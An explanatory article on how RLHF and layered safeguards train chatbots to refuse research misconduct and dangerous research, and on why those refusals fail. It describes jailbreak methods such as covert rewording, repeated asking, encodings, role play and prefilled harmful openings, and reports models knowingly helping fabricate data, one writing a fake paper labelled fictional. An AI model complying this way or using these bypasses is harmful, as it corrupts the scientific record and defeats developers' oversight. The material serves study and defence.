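# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial robustness as safeguards against harmful AI-assisted research

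## How language models are trained to refuse, and what counts as harmful research

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, from which it picks up facts, languages and skills. They then train it to behave as an assistant, in a stage called post-training, where it learns to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The part of post-training that teaches it to refuse is called refusal training. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model learns to write answers that the second one scores highly.

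Scientists use AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to plan experiments, write code, analyse data and draft papers. The same abilities can help someone fake a result or make something dangerous. Someone who is refused such help may reword the request, disguise it or split it into parts. Adversarial robustness is how well a safeguard holds up against deliberate attempts to defeat it.

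### Two kinds of harmful research

Research misconduct means making up results (fabrication), altering or dropping real ones so that the record misleads (falsification), or taking other people's words or ideas without credit (plagiarism) when proposing, doing or reporting research. For example, a doctoral student whose experiment has failed might ask a chatbot to invent forty rows of measurements that show a significant effect. This harms nobody in the laboratory, but it does damage later when others build on the false finding.

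Dangerous research can cause physical harm even when it is honest. For example, someone might ask for help making a known pathogen spread more easily. Every result may be true and every method properly reported, but better science would make the possible harm worse.

In *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications*, Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick (2026) similarly divide the threats to AI-assisted science into categories. They separate distorted findings, such as made-up compounds and protocols that nobody can reproduce, from the help that a manipulated model might give with modifying pathogens or breaking laboratory safety rules. The first category is broader than misconduct because it includes models' unprompted errors, whereas misconduct requires a person who means to mislead or does not care whether they do. They also argue that the usual public tests of model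 safety fit science badly because those tests concentrate on generic attacks and social stereotypes and mostly skip hazards such as unsafe experimental protocols.

Misconduct is fairly easy to define, though a given request can be ambiguous. For example, a statistician may want fake data to test software, which is legitimate as long as nobody passes the data off as real. Dangerous research is harder to define because much of it is dual-use, meaning its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Work on how a respiratory virus infects cells helps vaccine designers and could also help someone start an outbreak. A chatbot cannot tell these users apart by topic, and on its own it cannot check what they say about their jobs.

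Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, sort requests to OpenAI's models by wording alone. A request is benign if it is clearly harmless, malicious if it states or strongly implies harmful intent, and dual-use if the intent is unclear. They point out that a dual-use question can be safe to answer in outline but unsafe to answer in full detail, so a model that can only comply or refuse has no good option. If the model refuses every question about virology, ordinary biologists lose a tool they need. Turning down legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones is called over-refusal. If the model instead answers every question that sounds professional, it gives unsafe details to anyone who can phrase a request that way.

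OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, gives troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as an example of help that the company currently restricts for the general public. A vaccine laboratory might need such help in its everyday work.

Developers are trying to limit uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that its model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon.

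### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback was used to train simulated robots and game-playing programs before it was used on chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to teach these programs tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily specify or demonstrate, such as a backflip. They showed people two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They used the choices to fit a reward function, which turns behaviour into a score, and trained the program to raise its score. The backflip took about an hour of human feedback.

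Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3 and produced a model they named InstructGPT. To make a starting model, they had a team of about 40 contractors write examples of good responses, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using roughly 13,000 requests.

Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 requests by preference. Ranking is an efficient way to collect pairwise comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 of them.

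The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and returns a single number, r. The link between the numbers and people's choices is an old statistical formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds. If answer a scores 1 point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Researchers train the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the choices people made, in practice by minimising the negative logarithm of P for the answer people preferred.

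Reinforcement learning is the final step. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. The quantity to maximise is

$$E[r(x, y)] - \beta \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where x is a request, y is the answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. E stands for the average over requests and answers. The second term is a penalty for drift: the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving.

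The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and optimising hard against it tends to exploit its errors. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) observed this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised an assistant against the first model and used the second as a check. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model scored the assistant higher than the second did, which suggests that the assistant was exploiting quirks of the model it had trained against. Their drift penalty had a coefficient of 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty lowered the assistant's score by less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

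### One preference, worked through

One example is the student who wants forty invented measurements. In answer a, the model declines to invent them and offers to help write up the failed experiment honestly. Answer b is a tidy table of fake data. The numbers in the calculation that follows are made up, but the arithmetic is real.

Suppose the reward model initially scores a at 0.4 and b at 1.0, because b does what the user asked. The difference is −0.6, and the formula gives a 35% chance that a person will prefer a. The contractor prefers a, so the loss on this comparison is −ln 0.35, or about 1.04. Training reduces the loss by raising a's score and lowering b's. After many comparisons like this, the scores might be 1.6 and −0.4. The difference is then 2, the predicted chance that a person will prefer a is 88%, and the loss is 0.13. Adding 5 to both scores would change neither the prediction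 nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference between the scores.

Suppose reinforcement learning starts with a model that refuses 20% of the time and supplies the fake table 80% of the time, with no other possible answers. The objective then has an exact solution in which the new odds of refusal equal the old odds, 1 to 4, multiplied by e raised to the power (score difference ÷ β). With β at 1, the trained model refuses 65% of the time. Lowering β to 0.5 penalizes drift less and raises the refusal rate to 93%, while raising β to 2 reduces it to 40%. For any β above zero, the model still has some probability of supplying the fake table.

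This procedure does not inherently favour refusal. If the contractor had picked the table, the same steps would have taught the model to fabricate on request. This could have happened with InstructGPT, because Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training and asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. People also disagree about which response is better. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

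### Where refusals come from

The most direct way to train refusals with RLHF is to collect preferences about harm. Bai and colleagues built two separate datasets. For one, crowdworkers asked an assistant for ordinary help and picked the more helpful of two answers. For the other, they did red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard so that its developer can measure and repair it), in which they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of the two. The core collection held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. The two sets of preferences conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained on only one did much worse than chance on the other, though a model trained on the mixture could learn both.

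A flat "I can't answer that" was enough to score very well on the red-teaming requests, and it was easy to learn. Some early versions of the assistant also recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced these problems partly to their own instructions. Crowdworkers always marked the more harmful answer, and the conversation then continued from it, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid and hardly any thoughtful replies to bad requests. The researchers also gave examples of harm, such as planning a bank robbery, but let crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant, so whether faking a dataset counted would have depended on the individual crowdworker.

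Later that year, Anthropic replaced human judgements of harm with written rules. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful and a "constitution" of about ten principles. The model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer using a principle and rewrote it, sometimes several times. The researchers then trained a model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers to harmful requests and chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human harmlessness labels in an otherwise ordinary RLHF process, while people still supplied the helpfulness labels.

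One of the published instructions is for the model to identify anything "unethical" or "dangerous" in its answer, among other faults. This wording appears to cover both fabricated datasets and hazardous protocols without naming either. Crowdworkers judged the constitutional models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback alone. The constitutional models also explained their objections, whereas the older models gave evasive answers. The researchers admitted picking the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

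In both of these methods, the model learns from labels based on the rules and never has to learn the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method meant to teach the rules directly to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained without any safety data. It gives the model the relevant part of its safety policy, collects reasoning and answers that refer to the policy, and then deletes the policy from the examples. A model trained on these examples has to recall the rules and apply them. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning with a reward model that has access to the policy. OpenAI reported that o1, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o both at resisting attacks and at answering harmless questions that sound harmful. Improving on both measures is a stronger result than improving on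 either alone, since a model can always resist more attacks by refusing more.

Developers now combine these methods. According to *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), developers of reasoning models commonly train first on examples of safe reasoning, then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that follow a written safety specification. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra reasons over the company's policies, is trained against attacks, and gives "safe completions", which help as far as they safely can instead of fully complying or flatly refusing. Anthropic trains Claude towards the values in a published constitution, now much more than ten principles, and still pays crowdworkers to choose between answers and to attack its models. Human preferences still play a part, but written policies now determine much of what a model should refuse.

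### Average case and worst case

RLHF raises a model's average reward over a particular collection of requests. For InstructGPT, these were requests that OpenAI's customers had typed. A model can have a very high average reward and still fail on a request unlike any in the collection.

Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case because an attacker chooses the request. Let s(x) = 1 if the model answers request x safely and s(x) = 0 otherwise. Average-case performance is the mean of s(x) over the requests that normally arrive. Worst-case performance is the minimum of s(x) over everything an attacker could send, so a single failure makes it zero. In the student example, the model refused 93% of the time with β at 0.5. If each answer is an independent draw, a student who asks ten times has just over a 50% chance of getting the fake table at least once.

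A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it has learned to withhold, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole range of harmful requests. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the withheld help. This rate depends on how many tries count as one attempt. In one of its tests, OpenAI gives the attacker n attacks and credits the model with a success only if all n fail, which comes much closer to the worst case than a success rate per message.

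GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, scored very differently on the two measures. Its answers were safe about 94% of the time on OpenAI's standard evaluation of severe biology requests, but it resisted a fixed set of jailbreaks on severe biology in only 10.3% of cases. GPT-6 Astra, after further training against attacks, scored 99.8% on the first test and 98.2% on the second. Sol's jailbreak score was low partly because OpenAI had built the jailbreaks to break its earlier models and ran them without the other safeguards it uses in production. Still, the standard evaluation alone would not have revealed how vulnerable Sol was to these attacks. Astra's improvement looks real, because half of the jailbreaks came from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training.

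This weakness extends to the reward model. In an April 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues reported that their reward models scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections well above an honest "I don't know". They concluded that the reward models "are not adversarially robust". In a footnote, they suggested that penalising bad behaviour more heavily than the plain score does might improve a model's worst answers.

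### The layers of a deployed system

OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning, and says it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. It therefore adds other safeguards to the trained model, as Anthropic does.

The trained model is the first layer of safeguards, and its refusals can vary by user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a refusal boundary that the company can tighten for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so that GPT-6 Astra declines a wider range of dual-use requests from them. The second layer consists of safety classifiers, which are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous.

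Account monitoring looks across conversations, because a person can spread a harmful project over many that seem innocent. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross set risk thresholds and may respond with closer monitoring, tighter restrictions or a ban. Access rules determine who gets which version of the system. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The public gets Fable, which has extra safeguards in fields such as biology, while vetted people and organisations can apply for Mythos, where some of those safeguards are looser. OpenAI runs a similar trusted access programme for biology research, but still monitors members and prohibits the most dangerous help.

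All of these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model's parameters, so security against theft is needed too. Anyone with a copy of the parameters can run the model without classifiers, accounts or access rules. This is the normal situation with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

OpenAI bases its case for layered safeguards on a guess that someone attempting a biological attack would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so one bad answer would matter less than a steady supply of them. Layers help most when they fail independently. If an attack gets past each of two layers 10% of the time and the failures are unrelated, it gets past both 1% of the time, but the figure stays near 10% if the same trick works on both. OpenAI says it trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason.

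The extra layers do not cover both kinds of harmful research equally. OpenAI's misuse classifiers screen for biological and chemical dangers and for cyberattacks, and the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos also target high-risk, dual-use fields. A request for forty rows of invented data falls outside these categories, so whether the student gets the table depends mainly on the trained model and on how its preference data and written rules treated faked results.

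## Chatbots asked to help with research misconduct

Three tests published in 2026 measured how well chatbots' own training stops them from helping with research misconduct.

### One scenario, five versions

In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. They wrote 270 scenarios set in machine learning, biomedicine and the social sciences, covering ten categories of research norms. Fabrication, falsification and plagiarism are three of the categories, and together they make up research misconduct in the strict sense. The other seven go beyond it and cover transparency, peer review, authorship, conflicts of interest, data management, privacy, and the treatment of human and animal subjects. For example, a reviewer who deliberately stalls a rival's paper breaks the norms of peer review without fabricating, falsifying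 or plagiarising anything.

Each scenario has one benign version and four adversarial versions, in which the user asks for help that would break a norm. The adversarial versions range from most overt to most covert. In one scenario, a drug works for two weeks and then its effect fades. In the most overt version, the user says outright that they are hiding the later results. In the most covert version, the user presents two weeks as the natural length of the study and barely mentions what came after. In the benign version, the user asks for help reporting both periods. The dishonest aim is the same in all four adversarial versions, so differences in refusal among them should come from how openly the user states it.

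The first release, in May 2026, had only three versions of each scenario. The expanded benchmark has 1,350 requests. Each of the 16 models answered every request once, for a total of 21,600 responses. The table gives the models' average refusal rate and how often the main judge agreed with human reviewers.

| Version of the request | Refused | Judge matched the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 79.4% | 87.5% |
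| Overt | 55.5% | 93.0% |
| Covert | 45.4% | 77.7% |
| Most covert | 28.3% | 96.5% |

The models refused about four in five requests when the user admitted the dishonesty, and fewer than three in ten when the user hid it best. The field of science made little difference: refusal rates differed by at most 7.2 percentage points between fields for any version of the request. Covert wording takes no technical skill, since a scientist who avoids the word "hide" out of embarrassment makes the request more covert.

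### How far to trust the judges

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, labelled each of the 21,600 responses as refusal or compliance. A response counted as compliance if it meaningfully helped with the misconduct, made it possible or rationalised it. The two models agreed on 96.3% of the responses that both labelled.

Two models could agree because they make the same mistakes, so three people independently labelled a sample of 1,000 responses, 200 from each version. GPT-5.5, the main judge, matched the majority label on 90.8% of the usable cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.86.

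Covert requests were the hardest to judge. GPT-5.5 matched the human majority on only 77.7% of them, and the human raters were unanimous on only 77.2%. The ten-point gap between overt and covert requests is therefore uncertain. The gap between the most overt and most covert requests is much more reliable. Even if every disagreement in the sample was GPT-5.5's mistake and every mistake made the gap look wider, correcting them would still leave refusal rates of roughly 67% for the most overt requests and 32% for the most covert.

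The test also capped most answers at 400 tokens, or about 300 words, so the judges often saw only the beginning of what a model might have written. A model that started with a warning and then helped could look better than it was.

### Which requests and which models

Models refused more often when a request involved human and animal subjects or peer review. They refused less often when it involved transparency or the three acts that define research misconduct (fabrication, falsification and plagiarism). One possible reason is that harm to patients or animals resembles the physical harm that safety training emphasises, though this wouldn't explain the result for peer review.

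Newer models usually refused more often than older ones from the same developer, but they still refused covert requests less often than overt ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused fairly consistently however the user phrased the request, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o refused much less often when the wording was covert. The newest model in the test, GPT-5.4, came out in March 2026, so the results do not cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

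The benign version measures over-refusal. Meguimtsop and colleagues found that no model was both the most resistant to the most covert requests and the most helpful on benign ones. However, the loss of helpfulness looks small. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do About It?* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, tested eight models and found that they refused only 2% of the benign requests.

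When models did refuse, they usually explained the problem and suggested an honest alternative. In the first release of the benchmark, they did so in 78.3% of refusals of overt requests and 83.1% of refusals of covert ones. Fewer than 0.3% of refusals included useful help with the misconduct. That figure is low at least partly because the judges were instructed not to count an answer containing such help as a refusal.

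### Misconduct as a practical compromise

Each scenario also gives the user one of three intentions. Naive users do not realise they are asking for something wrong, some users want a shortcut because of pressure or convenience, and others openly intend misconduct. For the most overt requests, models refused naive users 90.5% of the time, openly dishonest users 76.2% of the time, and users who wanted a shortcut 71.6% of the time.

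Meguimtsop and colleagues concluded that models are especially vulnerable when a user presents misconduct as a practical compromise. If models simply became more cautious as requests became more unethical, they would instead refuse naive users least. The finding makes sense because RLHF rewards a model for solving users' problems, and someone who wants a shortcut usually has a real problem, such as a deadline or a gap in the data. The dishonest step may also look like ordinary editing. For example, shortening a methods section is normal, but it can mislead readers if it leaves out something they need to know.

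The follow-up study helps test this explanation. Meguimtsop and Acuna labelled the adversarial requests for nine features and compared requests with the same framing, category and intent. The refusal rate was about 7 points lower when the user's stated aim was to improve the document, and also about 7 points lower when the output would mislead only by omission. They then asked Claude Fable 5.1 to rewrite 200 requests, changing one feature at a time. Fable refused to rewrite 40 of them, and 116 of the rewrites passed the researchers' checks.

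The biggest change in the refusal rate, from 52% to 88%, came when the user asked whether an act was acceptable instead of asking the model to do it. This may explain much of the high refusal rate for naive users, since someone who doesn't know the rules is likely to ask about them. The question is also an easier test, because a model can answer it honestly by saying no, and the judges count that as a refusal.

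Another rewrite added the user's personal stake in the outcome and raised refusal from 55% to 63%, which complicates the idea that pressure persuades models. A personal stake isn't quite the same as a deadline, but the result suggests that models don't give in just because a user has a lot to lose. The ordinary appearance of the request may matter more, though the evidence for that is also incomplete. Changing the stated aim from misleading people to improving the document lowered refusal by only 3 points, which could be chance, and only 13 rewrites of that kind passed the checks.

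The ranking of the three intentions is less certain than the effect of covert wording. The researchers compared overt and covert versions of the same scenario, but each scenario has only one intention, so some of the difference between intentions could come from the scenarios. The gap between shortcuts and open misconduct is only 4.6 points. In the first release, the researchers also told the judge model the user's intention, which could have influenced its labels. The expanded benchmark's judging instructions omit the intention, and many models still refused shortcuts less often than naive requests.

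Even so, the weakness matters because scientists often justify misconduct to themselves as a sensible way to cope with deadlines, pressure and the demand for positive results, according to research that Meguimtsop and colleagues cite. The student with the failed experiment might ask how to present the data so that two awkward results don't distract from the trend, and might believe that this is fair, without ever asking for forty invented measurements. A deliberate fraudster can use the same wording just as easily.

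### Recognising a problem and still helping

Meguimtsop and Acuna found that models often help with covert requests even when they can recognize them as misconduct. They asked eight models directly whether fulfilling each request would be misconduct, and the models identified 91% of the most covert requests as misconduct. In separate conversations, where the user simply made the request, the models helped with 66% of the most covert requests that they had identified as misconduct.

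Models differed widely in how often they helped with requests they had identified as misconduct. Across all four adversarial versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% of these requests and GPT-4o with 72.5%.

The 91% figure probably overstates how well models recognise misconduct. They also labelled about a quarter of benign requests as misconduct when asked the same question, so the question itself seems to make them more likely to give that answer. The researchers asked for these judgements in a separate conversation, so the result can't show that a model detects misconduct while it is helping. It does show that most of these models have enough knowledge to object, so the failure lies at least partly in how training connects that knowledge to refusal.

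Meguimtsop and Acuna raised refusal rates by adding text to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation. One version told the model to state, before responding, whether a request would facilitate misconduct. This raised refusal of adversarial requests from 58% to 87%, and of the most covert ones from 33% to 76%. Another version listed ten principles of responsible research and told the model not to help anyone violate them, which raised overall refusal to 86%.

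Instructing models to assess requests first worked much better on some than on others. DeepSeek-V3.2's refusal rate for the most covert requests rose from 8.5% to 86%, while the rate for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose only from 5.6% to 31.1%. A similar instruction might have raised Gemini's refusal rate in SciIntBench, where the researchers told only Google's models to begin each answer by stating whether they would proceed.

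The instruction to assess requests first also raised the refusal rate for benign requests from 2% to 6%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common misconduct requests are. If they make up 1 in 100, then out of 10,000 requests the instruction would stop about 29 more of the 100 that involve misconduct and wrongly refuse about 396 more of the 9,900 that don't. It would probably cause fewer false refusals in practice, because the benign requests in SciIntBench were written to resemble misconduct and most of what scientists ask does not.

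### One request or a whole conversation

SciIntBench gives the user a single message, but a real user can reply to a refusal. Alexander Alemi and Paul Ginsparg tested what happens when the user does. Alemi is a researcher at Anthropic who worked on the project in a personal capacity, and Ginsparg is a physicist at Cornell University who founded arXiv, a repository where scientists post papers before peer review. ArXiv has had a surge of submissions, and the two wanted to know how easily chatbots would help people produce papers for it. They published their results in January 2026 as the Academic Fraud Inclination Metric.

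Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of 13 models on five classes of request, ranked by how malicious they were. The mildest came from curious amateurs looking for somewhere to post their ideas about physics, and the most malicious came from users who wanted to commit fraud, for example by submitting bad papers in a competitor's name. A language model judged how much each answer helped.

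OpenAI's GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when the user asked only once. When the simulated user kept the conversation going with simple replies, such as asking to hear more, all 13 models eventually helped with at least some requests. The Claude models resisted repeated requests best, and xAI's Grok models and early versions of GPT did worst. In one case, Grok-4 wrote a machine learning paper with invented benchmark results and described it as a fictional example, a label that offers little protection because the user can delete it.

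Models give in more often over a conversation than to a single request partly because even a small chance of giving in at each reply adds up over many replies. Training may also contribute. Matt Spick, a biomedical scientist at the University of Surrey who studies low-quality papers linked to language models, told *Nature*, in an article reprinted by *Scientific American*, that guard rails are especially easy to get around when developers make models agreeable to keep users engaged.

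Longer conversations can also work against the user by revealing what the user is hiding. When Meguimtsop and Acuna rewrote requests to state the facts that the output would conceal, the refusal rate rose from 49% to 65%. A user who has to explain a project in detail may give the model more reason to refuse.

The finding that every model eventually helped is also weaker than it sounds, because a model that gave in once would count the same as one that gave in constantly. The test counted information that could help a user commit fraud, as well as finished fake papers. The microbiologist and research-integrity specialist Elisabeth Bik thinks such information matters because it could eventually help someone produce a fake paper. But the same information may be harmless when given to a curious amateur, who isn't committing misconduct if they believe their theory.

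When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it used a narrower measure, which was how often a model generated fake scientific content. A language model played the user at five levels, again from a curious non-scientist to someone committing deliberate academic fraud. Anthropic told the simulated user not to contribute new ideas or do any of the work, so that the model under test had to supply the content. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the answers. Opus 4.6 generated fake content for one of 90 prompts, or about 1%, compared with more than 30% for Grok-3.

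One case in 90 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, which is still far below Grok-3's rate. The results of the two tests are also compatible, because a model might almost never write the fake paper itself but still sometimes give advice that would help someone else write it.

Both tests have an obvious conflict of interest. Alemi works for the company whose models scored best in his test, and Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, did most of the work of designing and running it. In Anthropic's own test, one Claude model judged another. Anthropic has checked for this kind of bias by giving Claude models the same transcripts, attributed either to Claude or to another company's model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave noticeably higher scores to transcripts attributed to Claude. Opus 4.5, the judge in the fraud test, scored them less than 0.2 points higher on a ten-point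 scale.

That check relied on labels, so it could not show whether a judge would favour Claude's writing style without being told who wrote the text. SciIntBench, by researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder, provides better evidence. It used an OpenAI model as its main judge and also found that a Claude model resisted covert requests relatively well. Claude's lead is therefore unlikely to be due only to Anthropic's involvement, though the size of the lead depends on what each test counts as help.

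### Whether a refusal prevents misconduct

A refusal prevents misconduct only if the user then gives up or does something honest instead. These tests used invented users, so they cannot show how often that happens.

Much research misconduct doesn't require a chatbot. A student can type forty plausible numbers into a spreadsheet in a few minutes, so a model that refuses to do it hinders the student very little. Refusal is a greater obstacle to someone who wants a whole paper, or a dataset convincing enough to survive scrutiny. Meguimtsop and Acuna cite earlier studies in which ChatGPT quickly wrote a convincing fraudulent medical article and produced a fake clinical dataset that supported a false conclusion. Speed also matters because it adds to the huge volume of spurious papers, which Anthropic says is slowing peer review and can drown out genuine findings by junior researchers.

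Refusals by one developer's model won't do much to stop a committed fraudster, who can rephrase the request, keep asking or switch to another chatbot. Because the fraudster needs only one chatbot to comply, the one with the weakest safeguards matters more than the average refusal rate.

Refusals probably do more for people who haven't made up their minds. A student under pressure might report awkward results honestly if a chatbot explains why dropping them would mislead readers and helps present them properly. Most refusals in SciIntBench included this kind of help. But models refused users looking for a shortcut least often, and those users are probably the most open to such help.

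Some of the damage involves no dishonest request. Language models sometimes invent references that look real, and authors may include them without checking. *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, from the University of Minnesota research centre CIDRAP, describes a search for references whose titles match no existing publication. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one such reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Fraudsters may have invented some of them, but careless use of AI could also explain part of the rise. An author who asks a chatbot for references on a real topic has made a legitimate request, so refusal training would not prevent the error.

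## Experiments on why trained refusals fail

SciIntBench found that dishonest requests often succeed when the user rewords them. Researchers have been looking for the causes of such failures since 2023. Most early experiments used models that are now obsolete, but later studies have tested many of the same ideas on newer ones.

### Conflicting goals and gaps in training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why trained refusals fail. One, which they called "competing objectives", is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these goals can conflict. For example, a book-club chatbot might be trained both to keep the endings of novels secret and to follow instructions exactly. If a reader asks for a summary of every chapter, the chatbot has to fail at one of these. A jailbreak of this kind sets up a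 similar conflict and works if the model puts another goal ahead of safety.

The other cause is "mismatched generalisation". Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests unlike any it has been trained to refuse. If the book-club chatbot's training to keep the ending secret was all in English, it may still reveal the ending to anyone who asks in Welsh, a language it learned in pretraining.

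Wei and colleagues tried about 30 types of attack on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the companies' own red-teaming. Without an attack, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude none. The best single attack worked on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 84% of those to Claude, and for every request at least one attack worked on each model. The researchers counted any on-topic answer without checking its accuracy, so these figures measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how useful the answers were.

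To test the first cause, the researchers kept the form of two attacks but changed the part meant to create the conflict. GPT-4's failure rate fell from 22% to 6% in one case and from 25% to zero in the other. The evidence for the second cause came partly from comparing models. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read requests in a certain encoding, so it gave no useful answer to them. GPT-4's greater ability let it read them, and it sometimes answered harmful requests that it would have refused in plain English.

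Training against particular attacks helped only with those attacks. Claude v1.3 resisted every attack based on role play, and there was some evidence that Anthropic had trained it to do so. But it also refused a harmless request that used role play, and it remained vulnerable to other types of attack.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem, because size does not remove a conflict between training goals and new abilities give safety training more to cover. They concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. But their evidence for both causes was indirect, because they could not inspect the companies' training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers do not understand well enough why safeguards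 fail.

The causes can also be hard to separate. A covert request for help with misconduct may succeed because it appeals to the model's helpfulness training, or because safety training included few similar requests. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for the second cause, finding that attacks a model resists individually can succeed in combination.

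Training against attacks looks more promising in the newest models. GPT-6 Astra resisted unfamiliar biology jailbreaks well, which suggests that its safety training generalised beyond the attacks it covered, at least within biology.

Reasoning models can also write out their reasoning about a conflict before they answer, but they do not always resolve it in favour of safety. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in written reasoning, has a category for reasoning that recognises the model should refuse and then argues against refusing. Another covers reasoning that treats a harmful request as acceptable because it is hypothetical or academic, which is an obvious risk when a user asks for help with research.

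### The first few words of an answer

Safety training can also fail because it changes too little of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained versions of two open-weight models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with their pretrained-only base models on 330 harmful requests. The safety-trained Llama 2 began its answer with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time.

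The researchers then wrote the opening of a refusal for each base model and let the model continue. The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for the Llama base model, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the opening used. The base models had learned in pretraining how a refusal usually continues. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by changing only the opening of a response.

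To find out whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues took harmful requests with harmful answers already written. They gave each answer to the trained model and the base model one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared the two models' predictions of what would come next. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also serves as the drift penalty in RLHF:

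$$D_k = D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here x is the request and y with the subscript <k is the part of the answer before token k. The divergence is zero if both models make the same prediction. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

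A hypothetical example shows why ordinary tests can miss this. The chance of a complete harmful answer is the chance that the model starts one multiplied by the chance that it then finishes. Suppose training cuts the first chance from 80% to 0.1% but leaves the second at 90%. The chance of a complete harmful answer falls from 72% to 0.09%, so the model does very well on ordinary tests. But if an attacker gets the answer started some other way, the model still finishes it 90% of the time. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the trained Llama produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

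RLHF tends to leave this gap because it scores answers the model wrote itself. A model that almost always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings it would need to learn to recover from. People who write example answers don't supply them either, since nobody naturally starts helping with a crime and then refuses mid-sentence.

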